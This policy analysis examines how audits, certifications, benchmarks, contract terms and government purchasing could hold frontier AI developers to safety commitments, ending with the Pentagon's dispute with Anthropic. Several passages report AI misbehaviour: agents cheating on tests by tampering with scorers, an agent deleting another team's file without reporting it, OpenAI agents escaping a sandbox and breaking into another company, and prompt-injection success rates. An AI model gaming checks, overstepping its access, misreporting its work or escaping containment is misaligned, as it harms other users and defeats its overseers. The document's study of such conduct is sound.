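Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often omit details of how tests were run, and sometimes mention an outside evaluator without naming it. Companies also tend to set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe their safeguards vaguely, so outsiders have few specific claims to check.

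More disclosure would help, but only up to a point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Other industries usually handle this problem by letting an outsider see the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

Certifiers already check whether companies meet standards for ordinary computer security. Many technology companies hold an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how they manage information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the controls that protect customers' data. Brundage and colleagues describe these practices as mature but say that outside checks for AI-specific weaknesses, such as poor protection of model weights, are far less developed.

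ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI. A certifier checks that a company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but the company decides how much risk to accept. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft had all obtained certificates for some of their AI services by spring 2025. Buyers can use the certificate to screen out suppliers that lack one, provided they check which services it covers, but they can't use it to rank the suppliers that have one.

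### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for stronger assurance. Its many contributors include staff at evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well and would gain from more demand for it. The paper defines an audit as a process in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards.

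One proposal is to have auditors judge the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the firm. For example, the auditor might approve a well-behaved public chatbot without being told that staff use a riskier internal model. The company might give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. Or it might secure its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

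How much of this an audit can detect depends on its AI Assurance Level (AAL). The costs below are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
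| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion; compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
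| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for voluntary standards. At AAL-1, an auditor would typically report that it spent three weeks with a system and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Many of the Seoul commitments concern how a company behaves, so a customer checking whether a developer kept them needs something closer to an AAL-2 finding.

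Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year with some investment, and that the two higher levels would be possible in 2027 at the earliest. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

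A million dollars is little to a company that earns billions, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. People and time are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and that evaluators rarely got more than a few weeks with a system and often only days. They also knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture or outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

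### Employee-like access

Access has improved since then, at least on paper. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. By mid-October Anthropic had started giving a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

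METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. For market discipline, publication matters as much as access, because customers cannot react to an audit that only the board reads. The White House Accord's audit duty does not require disclosure beyond the board.

Findings can also be published late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings appear. The delay is reasonable because a published weakness helps attackers until the company repairs it. But customers keep buying the product in the meantime, and by the time they read the report, its worst findings may describe problems that no longer exist. The repairs make the product safer, but customers learn little about how careless the developer had been.

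Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists other ways embedded evaluation could fail. Evaluators may lack access or resources, or the company may give their findings little weight in its decisions. Apollo wants developers to state explicit safety claims that evaluators can verify or falsify. This would also help buyers, because it is easier to base a contract term on a finding that a claim is false than on a long discussion of risk.

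### Whether buyers will demand audits

Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for customers to want audits. One audit can serve thousands of customers who would otherwise each have to investigate the developer. A company that chose an audited model could point to the audit in court as evidence of reasonable care. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, an idea already in the AIUC-1 standard.

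If most careful developers submitted to audits, buyers could draw conclusions about those that refused. A developer with a mediocre record would then have reason to accept an audit, because buyers might otherwise assume its record was worse. But this works only if enough developers volunteer at the start and buyers notice which ones refuse.

Brundage and colleagues write that "it is unclear how much market discipline alone can address safety and security". Some developers do not focus on business customers, and one start-up they name, Safe Superintelligence, does not prioritise selling to anyone. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, particularly in a young industry where profits could be years away. Buyers may also ignore harms to other people. And if only some developers pay for audits, an accident at an unaudited rival also damages trust in the audited ones.

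They therefore treat pressure from customers, investors and insurers as a stopgap until formal requirements exist. Next, they would prefer governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, although they concede that this would miss developers that don't sell to governments.

### What Gray Swan's test shows

A buyer who cannot wait for audits can look at how the product behaves. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

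One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table gives results for some of the 20 models tested.

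| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

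With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer should give little weight to its lead over Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance, and it should matter to a company that plans to let agents work unsupervised.

The ranking changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

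The scores are also a poor guide to a developer as a company. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and the worst model on the list. Outsiders cannot use the tests to learn whether a developer followed its own release rules, how well it guards its weights, or what its unreleased models do. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI agents escaped the sandbox that was supposed to isolate them during a cybersecurity test. Customers could not have learned from a finished product's score that OpenAI's containment was weak.

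Cheating is also hard to count. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to read a model's reasoning and actions and flag behaviour that breaks a test's rules. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but readers of a ranking with OpenAI at the top should know about it.

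### Grades for whole companies

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades developers rather than models. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, so it is not neutral, but it leaves the grading to outside experts. For the 2025 editions, the institute collected public documents, invited companies to answer a questionnaire and gave the evidence to the experts. The latest edition appeared in July 2026. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic came first in five of the six areas.

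*Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports overall grades for AI developers based on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The index covers governance and safety frameworks, which Gray Swan's tests leave out, and its letter grades are easy to understand. But much of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish, and Brundage and colleagues note that the experts' judgments are partly subjective. A single grade can also hide a serious objection. Krishan reports that the reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" even though the company ranked first.

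An F in the AI Safety Index does not routinely lead anyone to make extra checks, whereas a listing by the Financial Action Task Force does. A customer could set its own minimum grade, but none of the nine graded developers would meet a minimum of B.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Deep access does not help if the auditor has a reason to be lenient. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, so a strict agency could lose business to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

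A pass is weaker evidence of compliance when the auditor is lenient. Suppose half of all developers meet a standard, and a strict auditor and a lenient one each pass 95% of those that do. If the strict auditor also passes 20% of the developers that don't, a developer that passes has about an 83% chance of meeting the standard, up from 50% before the audit. If the lenient auditor passes 80% of them, the chance is only about 54%. Customers who cannot tell which auditor is strict therefore have reason to discount a pass from either.

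AI auditors are especially vulnerable to client pressure because they have so few potential clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. If an AI auditor worked only for the six companies in the White House Accord and earned the same amount from each, each would provide almost 17% of its fees.

Evaluators have tried to protect their independence from developers. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier developers and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Some evaluators refuse or limit money from developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit had done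 no paid evaluations when the policy was last updated, and that employees of Anthropic gave 32% of its 2025 revenue and employees of OpenAI another 6%, all as unrestricted donations.

Money is only one way to influence an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, does too little about pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report, which would remain even if every evaluator worked for free. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some critics attack evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

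There is good evidence that auditors report more accurately when the company they audit doesn't hire them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues took a random group of these factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could close those factories, so the same reform might achieve less where a standard is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business users or an industry levy could pay AI auditors, but they do not yet recommend any one arrangement.

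### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Several American proposals would keep private auditors but have the government license them, so an auditor that passed every developer could lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five licensed verifiers.

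Checking a sample of private verifiers' work takes far fewer experts than doing all of it, although a government would still need some. In Gujarat, repeating a sample of the measurements was one of the changes that made auditors more honest, and American inspectors review a sample of company audits for the same purpose. Weil objects that a government able to spot lenient verifiers would need much the same expertise that it relies on private verifiers to supply, but this seems too pessimistic.

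Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products and is widely trusted even though manufacturers pay UL to test their goods. Weil replies that UL earned this trust under a different arrangement. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because they paid when buildings burned down and needed to know which electrical equipment was safe.

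He argues that manufacturers can pay today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they look for the mark. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network may not harm the customer who bought it. American workplace safety rules also give UL some help by requiring many kinds of electrical equipment to have approval from a recognised laboratory.

Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers and require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a financial reason to judge developers accurately, since being too lenient would mean paying more claims and being too harsh would lose them customers. They could hire the same specialists as any other verifier, monitor the developer throughout the policy, and make coverage conditional on fixing problems. American car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests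 how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because they pay for the injuries.

An insurer's incentive to assess risk accurately weakens as the possible loss grows beyond its capital, because a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over costs it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. Weil accepts that premiums would be a poor measure of such risks. He would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme dangers.

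## What business customers can demand

A business has the most leverage over a software supplier before it signs the contract. It can ask for evidence, insist on terms or choose a rival, and most large companies have a formal process for doing so. They built that process around computer security and data protection, and many have since added questions about AI.

Frontier developers have good reason to care what business customers demand. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates that businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $47 billion a year in late May 2026. More than 1,000 business customers each paid over $1 million a year.

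### How a bank would buy a frontier model

Suppose a bank wants a frontier model to help its staff answer complaints, and expects to pay the developer $5 million a year. The bank first assigns the purchase a risk tier based on how badly a failure could hurt the bank or its customers. This tool will read account records, so it goes in a high tier. A tool that drafts marketing slogans would go in a low tier and get little scrutiny, even if it ran on the same model. The tier depends on what the bank does with the model, so the model's ability to help someone build a weapon would not normally affect the tier.

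The developer then fills in a questionnaire about where the bank's data will be stored, whether the developer will train on it, which subcontractors can see it, how often the model makes mistakes and what happens during an outage. Most of the answers are self-reported, so the bank also asks for documents from outsiders.

Business customers usually demand a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate for security and, increasingly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI. SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, an accountant judges whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, so a careful buyer asks for Type 2. Neither type covers what the model can do. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, but it concerns how a company manages its AI. For its Copilot assistant, Microsoft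 matched every control in the standard's annex to one of its existing practices and explained how that practice met the control.

If the documents are satisfactory, the two sides negotiate a contract. Five of its terms could support a safety standard.

| Term | What the developer normally promises | What the bank could add |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service works as its documentation describes | The developer followed its own published safety framework before releasing the model |
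| Indemnity | Usually to cover copyright claims against the bank | Losses from an AI agent's unauthorised actions |
| Audit right | To let the bank check its controls, or to supply an auditor's report instead | Access to the findings of outside safety evaluators |
| Incident notice | To tell the bank promptly about a breach that affects its data | Notice of serious safety incidents that do not involve the bank's data |
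| Exit | To return the bank's data and help it move elsewhere | A right to leave without penalty if the developer breaks a safety commitment |

The additions matter because the normal terms mainly protect the bank. If a developer's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, a clause about the bank's data would not require the developer to tell the bank.

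The law also helps banks get some of these terms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to include audit and exit rights in contracts for technology that supports their critical functions. A supplier that refuses these rights cannot sell to them for those purposes. Retailers have no such law and must bargain for the same rights.

When a bank's contract for an AI model comes up for renewal, the bank checks for new incidents, asks for up-to-date certificates and compares the price with those of competing models. It can then renew, ask for changes or replace the model. Its threat to leave is credible only if it has tested a substitute.

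### Which Seoul commitments the bank would check

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered parts. To compare them with a realistic questionnaire, suppose the bank combines the usual security questions with the 13 AI headings in Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026). Assessors use this template to check Microsoft's suppliers, and its AI headings include risk assessment, accountability, transparency, monitoring, incident response and failure of intended use.

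| Seoul commitment | Would the questionnaire touch it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Partly: it asks about risks in the bank's use of the model |
| 2. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No |
| 3. Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights | Partly: it asks about security, but mainly where the bank's data is involved |
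| 4. Set out what happens if a model crosses a threshold, and withhold it if safeguards are inadequate | No |
| 5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this | No |
| 6. Assign internal responsibility and resources | Yes |
| 7. Publish how the company is keeping the commitments | Partly: it asks for information about the product |
| 8. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk | No |

The bank would learn that someone at the developer is responsible for AI risk, but not what that person would do about a dangerous model. It could learn much of this by also asking whether the developer has a published safety framework and whether an outsider has confirmed that the latest release followed it. Asking would take almost no effort, but using the answers would be harder, because the bank would need someone who could judge them and would have to be willing to reject a useful product over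 a risk that falls mostly on other people.

### Microsoft's rules for suppliers

Microsoft publishes unusually detailed rules for its suppliers. Version 10, from October 2024, added a section on AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Microsoft told suppliers already using AI that they would get no new purchase orders until they met the new requirements. In version 11, Microsoft required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI in "sensitive uses", such as credit scoring, medical diagnosis and media generators that could produce election disinformation. Other AI suppliers could choose an independent assessment instead.

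Microsoft no longer makes that certificate compulsory. Under version 12, described in its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every supplier of AI systems must declare each year that it meets the requirements and support the declaration with either an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an independent assessment of the AI section. A SOC 2 report can count only towards the security section.

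Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide from a firm that carries out such assessments, lists the other changes. Microsoft dropped its requirement for red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before deployment. It also stopped requiring suppliers to identify demographic groups that the system might serve badly. But it banned suppliers from using prohibited AI practices in their work for Microsoft, and extended the independent check to companies that deploy other firms' AI systems. Schellman regards most of the revision as consolidation. Losing the red-teaming rule still seems a step back for wider safety, since it was one of the few requirements about how a model behaves under attack.

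The penalty is largely automatic. If a supplier misses its 90-day deadline, its status changes from "Green" to "Red" and Microsoft's purchasing tools block new orders. The scheme resembles the Financial Action Task Force's lists in that a Microsoft buyer only has to check the status. The guide includes large language models among its examples of covered systems, so in principle the rules apply to frontier developers.

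A Green status provides more limited proof. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, who has to validate the supplier's own declaration. The assessor cannot report a failed requirement in the letter, so the supplier must fix any problem before submitting the letter. This gets problems fixed, but neither a Green status nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps a buyer rank suppliers.

### JPMorgan's letters

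JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, is often cited as a buyer that has put pressure on AI suppliers. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, the bank's chief information security officer accused software companies of rushing out features at the expense of security (Opet, 2025). Opet asked them for continuous evidence that their controls work, not just annual compliance checks, and urged other customers to reject insecure ways of connecting outside software to their systems.

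Opet's letter is mainly about software that suppliers run in the cloud. He says AI spreads the danger faster, and gives the example of an AI calendar tool that could expose a company's email if attackers compromised it. He sets no deadline, contract term or penalty. Buckley (2025) wrote in *Infrastructure for Trust*, for the trade association techUK, that JPMorgan was now requiring suppliers to document their training data and fairness tests, but the letter contains no such requirement.

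JPMorganChase sets out its formal demands in its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), which it updated that December. The list of changes covers 20 areas of control, including encryption, privacy, incident management and recovery from disruption, but none is specific to AI. The bank does ask for regular red-team exercises, but these simulate attacks on the supplier's people and computer systems rather than test whether a model will do something dangerous.

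A second letter deals directly with AI. In *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, Fox (2026) told suppliers in February 2026 to design their systems so that people are not misled into thinking they are dealing with a human. He also asked for record keeping, human oversight, the ability to watermark or disclose AI-generated content, and CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. JPMorgan relies on these features to meet its own legal duties, so the letter mostly passes legal requirements on to suppliers. The bank may ask for more in private contracts, but its public documents do not show it enforcing a voluntary frontier safety standard.

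### What makes customers leave

Surveys suggest that buyers care about performance, cost and the protection of their own data. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when companies chose models. Another venture firm, Menlo Ventures, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers that year and found that 11% had switched suppliers in the previous 12 months, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing. Performance was the main reason for changing. These surveys provide little evidence about demand for wider safety, because both firms invest in AI developers and "security" in such surveys usually means keeping company data safe.

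Buyers act when a supplier threatens their secrets or systems. Opet writes that JPMorgan had to isolate some compromised suppliers over the previous three years. When Meta bought 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to do the same. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Both companies were probably worried that Meta, a competitor, might learn what they were building.

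Business customers are more forgiving of failures by a supplier they would struggle to replace. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. CrowdStrike still reported a gross retention rate of about 97% afterwards, helped by concessions to customers. Those customers had suffered the damage themselves, so it would be surprising if businesses were quicker to leave an AI developer over damage to someone else.

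Good evidence that business customers have left a frontier developer over a public safety failure is hard to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and thinks it probably picked up again in the fourth. Sales totals cannot show whether a safety failure caused a slow quarter, because prices, rival models or a shortage of computing power could each explain it. Comparing renewals before and after an incident would be a better test, but developers do not normally publish renewal figures.

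Some safety problems hurt the customer directly. An agent that deletes a colleague's files, as in Gray Swan's cheating test, is both unreliable for the buyer and misaligned in a safety researcher's terms. Commercial pressure should work best on this kind of behaviour. Customers have much less reason to object when a developer stores its model weights carelessly or skips a test for biological risks, because the product they use may be just as good.

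### How indemnities move losses to the developer

An indemnity can make a developer pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its customer. Suppose the bank publishes a report written with the model, and a publisher sues the bank for $20 million because the report copies its work. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of $5 million, the bank pays the other $15 million. If an uncapped indemnity covers the claim, the developer pays the full $20 million. That gives the developer a stronger reason to stop the model from copying text, which it can do for every customer at once.

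Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in the filing for its first public share sale in October 2026. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement resolved authors' claims against Anthropic itself, not a customer's indemnity claim, but it shows how large copyright claims can be and that the developer may have to pay much of the cost.

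An "uncapped" indemnity has no limit on the amount paid, but it can still be limited to certain kinds of claims. AI developers' standard indemnities mainly cover claims that a model or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. Even an uncapped indemnity of that kind would not cover the loss if an agent mistakenly emptied a bank account. Liability for agents is also unsettled. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warned investors of uncertainty over who is responsible for what its agents do and how far its contracts protect it.

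The promise is also worth only what the developer can pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to cover 1,000 claims like the bank's, which would total $20 billion. But customers share the same few models, so one flaw could hurt many of them at once. If 1,000 customers each lost $200 million, the total would be $200 billion, more than Anthropic's cash. Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

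Indemnities give developers a reason to prevent ordinary, insurable harms, but they are a poor tool for enforcing a rule about catastrophes. A buyer who cares about such a rule would do better with a warranty that the developer followed it and a right to end the contract if it did not, because the buyer can use both before any damage occurs.

### Few substitutes and standard terms

Buyers cannot bargain hard without an alternative supplier. Opet complains that companies have little choice but to depend on a few big software providers. JPMorgan has responded partly by working with smaller vendors, as Lori Beer, its head of technology, explained in American Banker's *The Most Powerful Women in Banking, No. 5, Lori Beer, JPMorganChase*. This helps less with frontier models, because a small vendor's product often runs on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, in which case the bank would still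 depend on the same developer. Some businesses could switch to Chinese open-weight models, but that would not necessarily reward better safety.

Customers also find it harder to leave a provider the more they use its product. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. Companies have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into their compliance procedures and the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it means redoing that work. The officers in Andreessen Horowitz's survey reported a similar difficulty with agents, whose instructions and safeguards they had tuned to a particular model.

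A customer's bargaining power also depends on how much it spends. A customer that pays $5 million a year provides about 0.01% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $47 billion, so even a contract that large gives it little power to change how the developer trains or releases models. It might still win a better incident clause, because the developer gives up little by agreeing to one. A small firm that signs up online usually accepts the standard terms, including the developer's cap on liability.

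Large buyers could have more influence if they made the same demands. Banks already use shared questionnaires to check suppliers' security, so each bank doesn't have to write its own and suppliers can reuse their answers. If banks added questions about safety frameworks and refused to renew contracts without good answers, a developer that broke its framework would risk losing a whole industry's business. The banks would have to coordinate without breaking competition law, and each would still be tempted to keep using the best model if its rivals did.

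## What governments can demand as buyers

A government can coordinate its buying more easily than a group of banks can, because one purchasing rule can bind all its agencies. It can also impose penalties that no private customer can, such as barring other companies from using a supplier in their government work.

### How public purchasing works

The American federal government has four main tools. Eligibility rules limit who can sell to it. For example, a company needs a security clearance to work on classified projects, and a cloud service needs authorisation under a scheme called FedRAMP, which usually involves an outside security assessment. Approved lists save agencies from repeating this work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, negotiates terms once and lets any agency order on them. Standard clauses put the same conditions into thousands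 of contracts. The government can also exclude a supplier. In the ordinary procedure, called debarment, the company gets notice and a chance to respond, and the ban normally lasts no more than three years.

Officials are less free than private buyers in other ways. JPMorgan can drop a supplier because it dislikes the chief executive. An American agency generally has to choose suppliers through a competition with published criteria, and losing bidders can challenge the result. The Constitution also limits how far officials can punish a contractor for its public statements.

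A rule for government sales can change a product for everyone if selling one version is cheaper than selling two. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. The government was the world's largest computer buyer, and manufacturers built the power-saving features into their ordinary machines. Purchasing rules can also spread a standard by encouraging professionals to learn it. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that when Californian cities required green certification for their own buildings, private developers there sought it more often and more local professionals qualified in it.

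AI developers can limit this effect by making a separate version for the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic did so. Safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. A rule about how a model behaves might therefore change only the government's version, so a rule about the company, such as how it guards its model weights, would be more likely to protect everyone.

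### What the American rules require

The current federal rules start with two memos that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, an agency must test a "high-impact" system before using it and monitor it afterwards. A system is high-impact if, for example, it largely determines a decision about someone's rights or safety. M-25-22, which covers buying, directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to favour American products.

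In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", and the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put it into practice that December. New contracts for language models must include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors must provide their acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

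This memo may give buyers useful safety evidence, since system cards often include safety tests, but its purpose is to detect bias. The memo does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

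The rule closest to frontier safety is a standard GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. A contractor must tell the government within seven days if a material change weakens a model's guardrails (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can run its own tests, including safety tests, and suspend use at any time. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains.

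The seven-day notice is more than most business customers get. But it applies only when guardrails become weaker, so a model that had weak guardrails from the start would not trigger it.

None of these rules requires a developer to keep the Seoul commitments, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or comply with the White House Accord.

The EU does not require this of its public buyers either. In March 2025 a group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission updated its model contract clauses for AI, with a full version for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Using the clauses is voluntary, and they cover the system a public body is buying rather than the developer's conduct as a whole.

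EU law may even obstruct broader demands. Under the 2014 procurement directive, a condition must relate to what the authority is buying, and the directive's preamble rules out requirements about a supplier's general corporate policy. A public hospital could ask how a developer tested the model on offer, but if it required the developer to keep the Seoul commitments for every model it makes, a rejected bidder might successfully challenge the decision.

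### Why the Pentagon turned on Anthropic

The clearest case of a government using its power as an AI buyer concerned safety restrictions that the government wanted to remove.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human deciding to.

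In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to include similar wording in all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic still refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

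Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

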